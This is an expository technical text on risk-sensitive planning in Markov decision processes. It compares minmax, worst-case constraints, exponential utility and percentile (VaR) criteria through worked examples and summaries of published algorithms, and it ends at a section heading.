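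The pessimism also builds up over a long plan. Suppose a journey has 20 legs, each with an independent 10% chance of a one-hour delay. The expected delay is 2 hours, and the worst is 20 hours, with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A minmax planner would rather take a detour that is certain to delay her by 19 hours.

The most serious objection to minmax is that it often gives every plan the same value. Suppose a rover has to cross a slope in 20 steps, and a fall at any point ends the run with a total return of −1000. At each step it can drive carefully, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling, or fast, with a 1 in 20 chance. Careful driving leads to a fall in about 0.2% of runs and fast driving in about 64%, but both have a worst return of −1000, as does every mixture of the two. The recursion therefore gives every action the same value, which makes the choice arbitrary. This situation is common because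 most physical systems have some small chance of breaking whatever they do.

Coraluppi and Marcus's tie-breaking rule helps a little. It chooses, among policies with the same worst case, the one with the best expected result. For the rover, the choice then depends entirely on expected return. According to Ermon and colleagues, Heger himself proposed ignoring outcomes with a probability below some level α. This makes the criterion depend on probabilities again, and it can exclude disastrous outcomes as well as trivial ones. At α = 0.05, the planner would ignore C's loss of 400 and rank C first.

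### A worst-case guarantee as a constraint

A more promising approach keeps the guarantee without maximising it. The planner sets a lowest acceptable return L, discards every policy that could fall below it, and picks the best of the rest by another criterion. Coraluppi and Marcus's version, mixed risk-neutral/minimax control, maximises expected return under this constraint. Ermon and colleagues allow any utility function u and maximise E[u(X)], where X is the return, subject to X > L in every possible run. A policy that meets this bound exists if and only if L is below the minmax value.

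For the four plans, a planner who maximises expected return under such a bound chooses A if L is below −100, D if L is at least −100 but below 45, and B if L is at least 45 but below 50. At 50 or above, no plan qualifies. The traveller gains more from this approach. Her three sensible policies are:

| Policy | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| Tight connection, then standby if she misses it | 70 | 0 |
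| Tight connection, then a new ticket if she misses it | 69 | 25 |
| Loose connection | 60 | 60 |

If she requires a guaranteed return of more than 20 points, she books the tight connection and buys a ticket if she misses it. This lowers her expected return by one point but raises her guaranteed return from 0 to 25. She would not have found this policy by maximizing only the expected return or only the worst-case return.

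The constraint makes the best policy depend on the reward collected so far, even when the objective is plain expected return. Standby is unacceptable here because she reaches the hub with 20 points and could end with 0. If she had arrived with 45, she could have taken standby, because she would have ended with at least 25. Ermon and colleagues therefore add the reward so far to the state, which makes the state larger. They also calculate the minmax values first, and stop exploring any branch where the reward so far plus the best guarantee from there does not exceed L. Most curved utilities need the larger state anyway, so for those the constraint only makes the search faster.

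Ermon and colleagues implement the constraint by setting the utility of any return at or below L to minus infinity. They say that this breaks the continuity axiom but keeps the other three. But it also breaks part of the independence axiom as stated earlier. If a planner prefers P to Q and mixes each with a plan that might violate the bound, both mixtures are equally unacceptable, so she no longer prefers the one with P.

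They tested the method on the road network of San Joaquin County in California, which has 18,263 junctions and 23,874 road segments. For one start and destination, the constrained policy improved the worst-case travel time without raising the average. For another, it improved the worst case but made the average trip longer.

They also tried a soft deadline. The planner got full credit for arriving within 3,100 time units, less and less up to 3,300, and none after that, with a hard limit of 3,843. The policy met the deadline much more often than the one with the shortest average time, but it also produced a cluster of trips at around 3,800, because the objective didn't penalize further delay within the hard limit once a trip was too late for any credit. A worst-case constraint only rules out returns beyond its bound, so the other criterion has to account for all the returns within it.

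The travel times on these real roads were simulated, and no segment could take more than one and a half times its average. This assumption makes a useful guarantee possible. A model that allowed for road closures might have had no acceptable bound.

Coraluppi and Marcus show that as the planner relaxes the bound on the worst return in their mixed criterion, her expected return never falls, and the policies she finds include every efficient one. A policy is efficient if no other policy improves on its expected return or its worst case without doing worse on the other. Choosing randomly between two policies does not help, because the mixture has the worse of the two worst cases and only an average of the two expected returns. On an infinite horizon with discounting, she can get close to the best policy by planning for a long finite horizon, but she may have to let the worst return fall slightly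 short of the bound.

Coraluppi and Marcus contrast this with exponential utility, which might seem a simpler compromise because it approaches minmax as its risk aversion β grows. In their example, converted to rewards, one action returns 0 or −2 with equal probability and another returns −1.02 for certain. A third returns −1.01 with probability 0.98, and −0.01 or −2.01 with probability 0.01 each. At β = 0.1 exponential utility selects the third action, even though the first has both a higher mean (−1 against −1.01) and a better worst case (−2 against −2.01). Coraluppi and Marcus count this against exponential utility. But the third action almost always returns about −1, while the first returns −2 half the time, and a cautious planner could reasonably accept a mean 0.01 lower to avoid that. The example is at least as good an argument against judging a plan by only its mean and worst case.

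The constraint does not help the rover either. No policy satisfies a bound of −1000 or higher, and every policy satisfies a bound below −1000, so the planner simply maximises expected return with no added protection. Careful driving differs from fast driving in the probability of a fall. García and Fernández describe an earlier definition of risk that measures this directly, as the probability that a run ends in an error state. That probability is 0.2% for the careful rover and 64% for the fast one.

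## Exponential utility: weighting bad outcomes at a fixed rate

To distinguish the careful rover from the fast one, a criterion must account for both how likely and how bad each outcome is. Exponential utility does this by maximising the expectation of −exp(−βX), where X is the return and β > 0 sets the planner's risk aversion. Each outcome therefore carries a penalty of exp(−βX), and the planner chooses the plan with the smallest average penalty.

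The penalty rises at a fixed rate as the return falls. With β = 0.02, it doubles for every 35 points lost, whether the return drops from 95 to 60 or from −365 to −400. The penalty for Plan C's loss of 400 is therefore about 13,400 times the penalty for its usual return of 75.

An average penalty is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it back into points. The certainty equivalent is the sure return that carries the same penalty as the gamble:

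CE(X) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)]

Plan D returns 45 or 95 with equal probability. At β = 0.02 the penalties are exp(−0.9) ≈ 0.407 and exp(−1.9) ≈ 0.150, which average 0.278, so the certainty equivalent is −50 ln 0.278 ≈ 64.0. The planner would give up about 6 points of D's mean of 70 to avoid the uncertainty. The table shows all four plans and an approximation that uses only the mean and the variance.

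| Plan | Mean | Mean − (β/2) × variance | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 44 | 7.5 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 56 | −30.6 | −239 |
| D | 70 | 63.75 | 64.0 |

D comes first, then B, A and C. A fails only once in ten runs, but that failure accounts for 86% of its average penalty. For C, the 4% chance of losing 400 accounts for almost all of the average penalty, and the planner would rather accept a sure loss of 238 than take the plan. The careful rover has a certainty equivalent of about −689 and the fast one about −978, so this planner chooses careful driving.

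### Why past rewards drop out

If every possible return rises by the same amount c, the certainty equivalent rises by c too, because the constant factors out of the expectation:

CE(X + c) = −(1/β) ln( exp(−βc) E[exp(−βX)] ) = c + CE(X)

Suppose the planner has already collected a reward C partway through a run. Under exponential utility, adding C to every outcome of the remaining options raises each option's certainty equivalent by C and leaves their order unchanged, so she can ignore C when choosing among them.

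Most curved utilities lack this property. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, give an example with the utility −√c for a total cost of c. The planner can accept a certain cost of 0.48 or take an even chance of a cost of 0.10 or 1.00. If she has already incurred a cost of 0.10, she should gamble, but if she has incurred 1.00, she should accept the certain cost. Koenig and Simmons note that only linear and exponential utilities avoid this dependence on past costs, so exponential utility is the only nonlinear one that allows the simple recursion that follows.

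Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this approach to MDPs. Their article *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) uses a backward recursion to maximise the certainty equivalent over a finite run. To see why it works, suppose an action pays r and leads to s′, and let R be the random reward still to come from there. Given s′,

E[exp(−β(r + R))] = exp(−βr) E[exp(−βR)] = exp(−β(r + CE(R)))

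The planner can thus replace the whole uncertain future after s′ with one sure amount, CE(R), and whatever r was, she wants that amount to be as large as possible. Let Vₜ(s) be the best certainty equivalent of the reward still obtainable from state s at step t, with Vₕ(s) = 0 at the end. Averaging the penalties over the possible next states gives

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ −(1/β) ln Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp( −β[ r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ] )

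This takes about as many operations as the recursion for expected return, and the resulting policy needs only the current state and step.

The traveller with a connection to make can apply it at β = 0.02. The recursion starts at the hub, after a missed flight:

- Standby gives 40 or −20 with equal probability. The average penalty is ½(0.449 + 1.492) ≈ 0.971, so its certainty equivalent is about 1.5.
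- A new ticket gives 5 for certain, so she buys the ticket and this state is worth 5.

At the first step, she compares the two bookings:

- The tight connection pays 20 at once and then leads to 60 with probability 0.8 or 5 with probability 0.2. The average penalty of the later part is 0.8 × 0.301 + 0.2 × 0.905 ≈ 0.422, which gives 43.1, and the total is 63.1.
- The loose connection is worth 60.

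She books the tight connection and buys a ticket if she misses it. This plan is the same compromise between expected return and minmax that earlier required an explicit limit on the worst return.

Howard and Matheson also looked for the fixed policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step in runs that go on indefinitely. *Paper Note: Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024) summarizes their article and gives the calculation. For a given policy, they form a matrix by multiplying each transition probability by exp(−βr). Its largest eigenvalue, ρ, is the factor by which the average penalty eventually grows at each step, so the certainty equivalent per step is −(1/β) ln ρ. Their algorithm evaluates a policy, switches each state to the action that now looks best, and repeats. According to Koenig and Simmons, this analysis assumes that the system can get from any state to any other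 under every policy. The analysis therefore doesn't cover the rover, which cannot continue after a fall.

### Between the average and the worst case

For small β, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Expanding the exponential gives

E[exp(−βX)] = 1 − βE[X] + (β²/2)E[X²] − …

Taking the logarithm, with ln(1 + y) = y − y²/2 + …, turns this into −βE[X] + (β²/2)(E[X²] − E[X]²) − …, and dividing by −β gives

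CE(X) ≈ E[X] − (β/2) Var(X)

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exact, because E[exp(−βX)] = exp(−βμ + β²σ²/2). A planner choosing only among normally distributed returns therefore ranks them the same way under exponential utility as under mean minus variance with λ = β/2.

The approximation works well for D, giving 63.75 when the exact value is 64.0, but for A it gives 44 instead of 7.5. Most of the difference comes from the next term in the expansion, (β²/6)E[(X − μ)³], which depends on how skewed the distribution is. This term is zero for D, which is symmetric, and −38.4 for A. Variance treats deviations above and below the mean alike, but exponential utility gives much more weight to A's rare large loss.

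As β approaches 0, the variance term vanishes and the certainty equivalent approaches the expected return. At the other extreme, suppose that the lowest return, m, has probability p. The average penalty is then at least p exp(−βm) and at most exp(−βm), so

m ≤ CE(X) ≤ m + (1/β) ln(1/p)

As β grows, the upper bound falls to m, the value that minmax uses. For plan A at β = 1, the certainty equivalent is within 2.3 points of −100. Even a very risk-averse exponential planner can distinguish between the rovers when minmax cannot, because p still appears in the bound at any finite β.

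Between these extremes, the planner's choice changes only at certain values of β. Among the four plans, she takes A when β is below about 0.0049, D when it is between that and about 0.138, and B above that. The traveller uses standby when β is below about 0.011, buys a ticket after a missed connection when it is between that and about 0.029, and books the loose connection above that. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) proves that in any finite-horizon problem with finitely many states and actions, a finite set of policies includes an optimal one for every β, which makes searching over β practical.

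### Adapting an ordinary planner

Replacing each reward with its utility and then maximising the expected sum generally does not maximise the expected utility of the total reward, because the utility of a sum differs from the sum of the utilities. Koenig and Simmons suspected that many researchers thought it did. With the exponential utility u(x) = 1 − exp(−0.02x), for example, a single payment of 100 has a utility of 0.86, while two payments of 45 have utilities of 0.59 each, or 1.19 together. A planner using this method would therefore choose a sure 90 in two instalments over a sure 100 in one.

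Koenig and Simmons change the transition probabilities instead. In the recursion, the only effect of a reward r is to multiply the penalty of what follows by exp(−βr). The planner can therefore multiply each transition probability by exp(−βr), set the rewards along the way to zero, and keep only the utility of the final state. The new problem has the same structure as the old one, apart from one extra state.

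The method is simplest for a risk-seeking planner, whose β is negative. Koenig and Simmons give the example of a robot in a contest where only first place counts, because a slow robot may need to take chances to win. Suppose a robot gripper places a block correctly with probability 0.1 and drops it with probability 0.9, and each attempt takes one minute. If the planner's utility halves with every extra minute, the method halves these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.45 and assigns the remaining 0.5 to the extra state, a dead end worth nothing. Maximising expected utility is then the same as maximising the probability of reaching the goal. A planning program can do this without representing costs or risk attitudes, and any improvement it finds in the transformed problem also improves the original plan.

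Koenig and Simmons tested the idea on a task of stacking and painting blocks. One plan always took 6 minutes, while another took 21 minutes on average but could finish in 3 with luck. A risk-neutral planner chose the 6-minute plan, as did a risk-averse planner at every β. A strongly risk-seeking planner chose the other plan.

The same transformation is less convenient for a risk-averse planner. If her penalty doubles with every extra minute, the gripper's probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.2 and 1.8. These add up to more than 1, so they are no longer probabilities, and a program that maximises the chance of success cannot use them. Dynamic programming still can, but it needs extra care if the plan can return to the same state indefinitely.

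### Choosing β

The parameter β has units. If returns are in dollars, β is a number per dollar, and a planner who switches to cents has to divide it by 100. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, warn that keeping the same β can reverse a preference. At β = 0.02, for example, D beats B. Multiply all the returns by ten, so that B pays 500 and D pays 450 or 950, and B wins at the same β. The general rule, for any c > 0, is

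CE(cX at β) = c × CE(X at βc)

Dividing β by ten restores the original choice, so a change of units causes no difficulty if the planner converts β. A real tenfold increase in the stakes is more serious, because the planner then has to behave as if her β were ten times larger, even if she also has ten times as much money.

β is difficult to choose because it has little intuitive meaning. Marthe and colleagues say that, for this reason, practitioners often prefer criteria based on percentiles. In one of their comparisons, Hau and colleagues set β to 0.5 because they knew of no general way to find the β that matches a given percentile.

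A planner can also work out β from a gamble she understands. Let G be the largest amount for which she would accept an even chance of winning G or losing half of G. Setting the gamble's certainty equivalent to zero gives β ≈ 0.96/G. A planner with β = 0.02 would therefore accept such bets up to about 48 points and refuse larger ones. However, her answer for small bets may not describe how she feels about a loss of 400.

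### Constant risk aversion

Ignoring past rewards simplifies planning, but it means the planner's caution never depends on how much she has. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe the standard measure of risk aversion, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −u″(x)/u′(x), which for exponential utility equals β at every x. A planner would therefore give up the same amount to avoid a given gamble whether she had 110 points or a million, though most people would expect her to be more careful with 110.

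One reply is that the exponential form is a good enough approximation. *Risk sensitive and mean variance optimality in Markov decision processes* cites work by Craig Kirkwood showing that a suitably chosen exponential approximates a general utility function very well in most cases. The approximation works well when the stakes are small relative to the planner's wealth, and least well when a plan puts most of that wealth at stake. With a wealth of 1,000, plan A has a certainty equivalent of 78.1 under both logarithmic utility and exponential utility with β = 1/1000. With a wealth of 110, logarithmic utility gives 44.9 and exponential utility with β = 1/110 gives 54.2, so A ranks above B's sure 50 only under exponential utility.

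Under constant risk aversion, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, because the average penalty of a sum of independent returns is the product of their average penalties. At β = 0.02, a hundred runs of A are worth 100 × 7.5 = 750, and a hundred runs of B are worth 5,000. The planner therefore chooses B every time, although a hundred runs of A would almost certainly give the higher total.

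Samuelson's proof applies to this kind of planner. She prefers A to B only if β is below about 0.010, whether there is one run or a hundred. This is consistent, but it suggests that a β chosen from small bets can be far too large for a long plan in which many small risks add up. It is safer to choose β by considering gambles about as large as the whole return.

### Infinite penalties

If a run can last indefinitely, the average penalty may be infinite even though the expected return is finite. Suppose the gripper keeps trying until it places the block, each attempt costs 1 point, and an attempt fails with probability q. Koenig and Simmons show that the average penalty is a sum of powers of q exp(β), which gives

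E[exp(−βX)] = (1 − q) exp(β) / (1 − q exp(β)), if q exp(β) < 1

and infinity otherwise. With q = 0.9, the gripper needs 10 attempts on average. The certainty equivalent is −13.4 at β = 0.05 and −30.3 at β = 0.1, but from about β = 0.105 it is minus infinity. Long runs of failures become rarer by a factor of 0.9 with each extra attempt, but their penalty then grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks.

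The planner now has the same problem as under minmax. At β = 0.11, a gripper that fails 92% of the time and one that fails 95% of the time both have a value of minus infinity, so she cannot use the criterion to pick the better one.

A planning program may also fail to detect the problem. At β = 0.11 and q = 0.9, the formula above gives an average penalty of −24, which is impossible because every penalty is positive. But −24 solves the equations for the policy's value, so a program that only solves those equations can return it. Koenig and Simmons note that such plans are easy to recognise because they contain a cycle whose weights multiply to more than 1. *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives* (Liu, 2005) gives several sets of conditions under which the values stay finite.

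With a fixed horizon and bounded rewards, the average penalty is always finite. This removes the problem of infinite penalties for many single-run plans, such as a journey with a last possible arrival time. But a time limit chosen only to keep the penalty finite can determine the result. Above β = 0.105, the gripper's certainty equivalent keeps falling as the limit increases, so the planner should check whether her choice depends on the limit.

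### Discounted rewards

Discounting future rewards also keeps the total bounded, but it changes the planner's risk aversion over time. With a discount factor γ, a reward at step t counts γᵗ times its face value. By the scaling rule above, she then has to judge gambles at that step, measured at face value, with βγᵗ in place of β. Hau and colleagues build this into the recursion:

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ CE( r(s, a, s′) + γVₜ₊₁(s′) at βγᵗ )

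Suppose the planner chooses between plans A and D at every step, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.02 at step 0. She takes D at first, but by step 14 her effective β is 0.0046, below the 0.0049 at which she switches, so from then on she takes A. She now accepts a risk that she refused earlier, although the plans haven't changed. Exponential utility can therefore require a policy that changes with time, whereas with expected return, a discounted problem without an end always has a best policy that is the same at every step.

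Zhang, Sinha and colleagues credit Stratton Jaquette with first noticing this (*Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). In *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976), he showed that best policies exist but need not stay the same over time.

The shrinking β also makes the calculation easier, because the planner eventually becomes almost risk-neutral. Hau and colleagues use the recursion for the first T steps and the ordinary risk-neutral policy after that. This approximation lowers the certainty equivalent by at most βγ²ᵀΔ²/8, where Δ is the largest possible range of the discounted return. With β = 0.02, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 100 points, using the recursion for the first 20 steps limits the loss to 0.37 points.

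The adjustment was tested on five small problems as part of a method that tries many values of β. In a problem where an agent swims against a current, the average return over the worst tenth of runs was 382 with a shrinking β and 217 with a fixed one. The fixed β also did worse in the other four problems, though by only one point in one of them. The adjustment is therefore worth making if the discounted total is the real objective.

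Whether it is depends on why she discounts. If a later reward is worth less to her, for example because she could have invested the money, a later gamble also puts less at stake, so it is reasonable to worry about it less. If the discount stands for a 10% chance that the process stops at each step, she should add the stopping to the model as a chance event and leave the rewards and β unchanged. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* cite the control theorist Peter Whittle, who also held that the right treatment depends on how one interprets the discount.

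Some researchers keep β fixed and reapply the certainty equivalent at each step of a discounted problem. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this guarantees a best policy that doesn't change over time. However, the policy no longer maximises the exponential utility of the discounted total.

### Learning from experience

The recursion needs known probabilities. A learner that has only samples cannot simply average its estimates of the certainty equivalent, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. In 2002, Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier objected that there was no obvious way to design a model-free learning algorithm for exponential utility. They proposed changing how the learner responds to surprises while leaving the rewards unchanged.

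In Q-learning, the surprise is the gap between a new sample and the current estimate, called the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Mihatsch and Neuneier scale δ before the usual update, multiplying it by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative, where κ lies between −1 and 1. When κ is above 0, a negative δ moves the estimate further than a positive δ of the same size, so the estimate settles below the average. As κ approaches 1, the learner barely raises its estimates, much as in Heger's worst-case rule.

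For the traveller's standby option, which gives 40 or −20 with equal probability, the estimate settles where the weighted errors balance, at 10 − 30κ. With κ = 0.3, standby is worth 1 point, so she buys the 5-point ticket. If all the rewards become ten times larger, so do all the estimates, so κ does not have to change with the units. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2014) extends the approach to other utility functions of the error, some of which reproduce the way people treat gains and losses differently.

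The original objection is now much weaker. The average penalty, unlike its logarithm, is an ordinary expectation, so a learner can estimate it from samples of exp(−βr) times the estimated penalty for the rest of the run. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this multiplicative form in an algorithm that learns without a model. A large β still makes learning hard in practice, since a few rare outcomes can dominate the average, as they do in plan C.

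Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule has a drawback for a plan that gets only one run. Because it adjusts for risk at every step, its value for a policy depends on when the planner learns the outcome as well as on the distribution of the total return. Suppose the traveller books the tight connection and goes on standby if she misses it. With κ = 0.3, the rule values this policy at 61.3. If a single draw decided the whole journey, with the same probabilities of returning 80, 60 and 0, the rule would give 64.1. Exponential utility gives the same value in both cases.

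## Percentile criteria: a return reached with a stated probability

A traveller may not know what her β should be, but she can easily say that she wants at least a 95% chance of reaching a meeting by noon. Percentile criteria let her plan from a statement like this. She fixes either the return she needs or the probability of failure she will accept, and optimises the other.

If she fixes a target return z, she minimises the threshold probability P(X < z), where X is her return. If she fixes an acceptable probability of failure α, she maximises the value at risk (VaR), which is the highest target that she misses with probability at most α:

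VaR(X at α) = max { z : P(X < z) ≤ α }

Both take the probabilities as known, unlike Erick Delage and Shie Mannor's percentile criterion, which covers uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

### One curve read in two directions

Both quantities can be read from the curve that plots P(X < z) against z. A planner can start with a target return on the horizontal axis and read off the probability of falling below it, or start with an acceptable probability on the vertical axis and read off the return. VaR(X at α) ≥ z exactly when P(X < z) ≤ α. The table gives three points on the curve for each of the four plans, along with the 5th percentile.

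| Plan | P(X < 50) | P(X < 75) | P(X < 100) | VaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −100 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 75 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 45 |

The planner chooses B with a target of 50, C with 75, and A with 100. If she fixes α instead, she chooses B when α is below 4%, C from 4% up to 10%, and A from 10% upwards. She never chooses D, which came first under exponential utility at β = 0.02.

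Plan A's curve is flat at 0.1 between −100 and 100, so any return in that range could count as its 10th percentile. The definition above takes the highest, 100, but some authors take the lowest, −100. The choice matters for the algorithms below.

### The case for percentiles

The main advantage is that people understand the guarantee. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, report that Amazon sets targets for its cloud services at the 99.9th percentile. An average can look good even when a few customers get very poor service. For a plan that gets one run, the percentage is a probability rather than a share of customers. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a physician who maximises the 10th percentile of a cautious patient's health gain, so that the patient has a 90% chance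 of gaining at least that much.

Percentiles also depend only on the order of the outcomes. If the planner multiplies every return by ten, or replaces it with its logarithm, her choice at a given α stays the same. She could even use outcomes without numbers, such as "cured", "improved" and "unchanged".

A percentile forecast is fairly easy to check against records, because about 5% of returns should fall below a correct 5th percentile. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, say that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, kept VaR for one type of credit risk for this reason.

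### Why the planner has to remember her total

Suppose the traveller has missed her connection and needs a total of 50 points. If she has 20 points so far, the new ticket would bring her to only 25, so she should go on standby, which brings her to 60 half the time. If she has 45, the ticket brings her to exactly 50, so she should buy it. Her best action depends on how many points she already has, even though she is at the same desk with the same options.

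As with most curved utilities, dynamic programming still works if the planner adds the reward collected so far, C, to the ordinary state s. Let Fₜ(s, C) be the lowest achievable probability of finishing below the target z from this accumulated-reward state at step t. At the end of the run, Fₕ(s, C) is 1 if C < z and 0 otherwise. For every earlier step,

Fₜ(s, C) = minₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Fₜ₊₁(s′, C + r(s, a, s′))

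This is the recursion for expected return in a problem with a single payment at the end, namely 1 point for reaching the target.

Suppose a planner picks one of the four plans, sees the result, and then picks again, with repeats allowed. She needs a total of 145.

The recursion starts with the second choice. If she has 95 points, she needs 50 more, and B is certain to provide them. If she has 45, she needs 100 more, which only A can provide, with probability 0.9. Repeating this for every possible first result gives:

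| First plan | Points so far | Best second plan | Probability of missing 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, or −100 | B or D after 100; none can help after −100 | 0.1 |
| B | 50 | A | 0.1 |
| C | 75, or −400 | C after 75; none can help after −400 | 0.078 |
| D | 95, or 45 | B after 95; A after 45 | 0.05 |

She should start with D, play safe if it goes well and take a risk if it goes badly. Her probability of missing the target is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. No policy reaches a higher target with a failure probability of 5% or less, so 145 is also the best 5th percentile. If she had to choose both plans in advance, the best she could do would be 125, using B and C.

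In the earlier *Percentile Performance Criteria for Limiting Average Markov Decision Processes* (1995), Jerzy Filar, Dmitry Krass and Keith Ross defined the return as the average reward per step over an endless run. According to Gilbert and colleagues, they showed that there is then a best policy that needs no memory and depends only on the current state. Intuitively, the rewards from any finite stretch have no effect on an endless average. They do affect the total of a run with a fixed end, so the result doesn't help the planner above.

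### Algorithms for a target

Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (*Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, 2014) look for the policy most likely to reach a goal within a cost budget, such as a truck's delivery deadline. They extend each state with the unused budget, which gives the same information as the cost so far.

The standard method, value iteration, updates every pair repeatedly until the probabilities settle. Hou and colleagues reduce this work by relying on costs never being negative, which means a pair can't lead to one with a larger unused budget. The planner can therefore finish the pairs with smaller budgets first, and needs repeated updates only where a group of states can loop at no cost.

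They turned this idea into two main algorithms. TVI-DFS begins at the starting state with the full budget and visits only the pairs reachable from there. TVI-DP begins at the goals with a budget of zero and works upwards, so it also finds the best policy for every smaller budget, which is useful if the deadline might change.

On random problems with 10,000 states, one goal and a budget equal to the lowest expected cost, the best policy reached the goal within budget 64% of the time. Value iteration took 478 seconds to find that policy, TVI-DFS 18 seconds and TVI-DP 10 seconds.

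The results were more mixed on eight problem types from a 2011 planning competition. TVI-DFS beat value iteration on all of them, though only slightly on some. TVI-DP was slower than value iteration on five of the eight at every budget tested, even though the paper's conclusion describes both algorithms as faster. TVI-DP was slower partly because it also solves for budgets that weren't requested. The reported times also favour value iteration because they exclude the time it needs to build the extended problem.

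A planner who has fixed α instead of a target can run the same algorithms repeatedly, as Gilbert and colleagues do with a binary search. They try a target halfway between the lowest and highest possible returns and find the lowest probability of missing it. If that probability is at most α, they try a higher target, and otherwise a lower one. In the two-step example the total lies between −800 and 200, so ten rounds locate the best 5th percentile to within a point. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) uses the same two-level structure and proves that for a finite horizon, the planner never needs to randomise if her policy can depend on the history.

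### Dividing the probability of failure

Li and colleagues solve for VaR without tracking the reward so far. Their extended state holds a percentile level instead, which is the probability of failure the planner can still afford. At each step, she divides her current allowance among the possible next states. Write Vₜ(s, α) for the best VaR of the remaining reward and q(s′) for the allowance in state s′. Then

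Vₜ(s, α) = maxₐ max_q minₛ′ [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, q(s′)) ], subject to Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ α

The formula works because the overall probability of missing a target is the average of the probabilities of missing it from each next state. The minimum appears because she has to reach the same target from all of them.

In the two-step example, D's two results serve as the next states, and the planner has a failure allowance of 0.05. If she gives each branch 0.05, plan C is best in both and adds 75. The branches then reach 170 and 120, so she can guarantee only 120. She does better by allowing no failure after the good result and 0.1 after the bad one. Plan B then brings the good branch to 95 + 50 = 145, and plan A brings the bad branch to 45 + 100 = 145.

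Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found an error in the original version of this method. Li and colleagues define a percentile as the lowest value where the curve is flat, so the median of a coin toss that pays 0 or 1 should be 0. But their formula lets the planner assign her whole allowance of 0.5 to the losing side, ignore that side and report a median of 1. Requiring the allowances to add up to strictly less than α corrects this, as does defining the percentile as the highest value, as in the version above. With either correction, the method finds the best policy for VaR. It can fail for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The formula for CVaR takes a minimum over the ways of dividing the allowance, and the planner cannot always swap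 that minimum with her maximum over policies.

One pass of the recursion gives the best return at every percentile. Li and colleagues suggest comparing these returns with the percentiles of the policy that maximises expected return. If the gap is small, the planner can keep the simpler policy. But the comparison can overstate the gain from switching, because each percentile may need a different policy and she can carry out only one.

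They applied the method to a model of HIV treatment, in which a woman decides every six months whether to start lifelong drugs that protect her immune system but raise her risk of heart disease. Her return is measured in quality-adjusted years of life. For a 60-year-old with 200 immune cells per cubic millimetre, a risk-averse policy delays treatment and a less risk-averse one starts it at once. The recommendations were unstable near the points where the best action changes, which is a reason not to rely on them in borderline cases.

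Hau and colleagues (2024) replace the division of allowances with random sampling. For each possible next state, they draw a level u at random between 0 and 1 and look up the best VaR at level u from that state. Adding the immediate reward gives one sample, and the α percentile of such samples is the required value. For plan D, the samples are 95 with probability 0.02, 120 with probability 0.03, and 145 or more otherwise, so the 5th percentile is again 145.

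This form suits a learner that has samples but no model. Their VaR-Q-learning algorithm provably converges to an approximation that becomes finer with more levels. They first tested policies computed from a known model on seven small problems, comparing the 25th percentile of the return. Their policy scored 4.78 in a gambling problem, against 3.14 for the policy that maximises expected return, and 968 against 957 in an inventory problem. It did better than every other method in five problems and tied with several risk-averse ones in the other two. In a separate test, the learning algorithm's estimates approached the values from the known model.

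### The cost of the larger state

Keeping track of the total can make the problem much larger. In Hou and colleagues' test with 10,000 states, TVI-DFS handled over 28 million groups of state-budget pairs. They built smaller versions of four of the eight competition problems because every original version of those four was too large for their computer's 8 GB of memory.

For whole-number rewards between −R and R, Li and colleagues' method needs on the order of |A| × |S| × h × max(Rh, |S|) operations. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and R = 100, that is about 1.6 million operations, 200 times as many as for expected return. If the rewards aren't whole numbers, the number of distinct totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The planner can round the rewards or store only some of the percentile levels, but either makes the answer less exact.

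Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. They ask whether any policy, including one that depends on the cost so far, meets a condition on total cost, such as staying within a budget, with at least a given probability. If the process can never return to an earlier state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Few researchers expect a fast general algorithm for it. If states can repeat, the problem is EXP-complete, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

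These results measure difficulty by the number of digits in the input, and a budget of a million has only seven. The running time is polynomial in the budget itself, so a journey planned in minutes may be easy to solve, while a large financial budget planned to the cent is not. Considering only policies that ignore the running total changes the problem, because the best of them can be worse than the best policy overall, as the drop from 145 to 125 shows. If the exact calculation is impractical, a planner can use exponential moments to get a lower bound on the percentile.

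### Large losses, combined risks and desperate gambles

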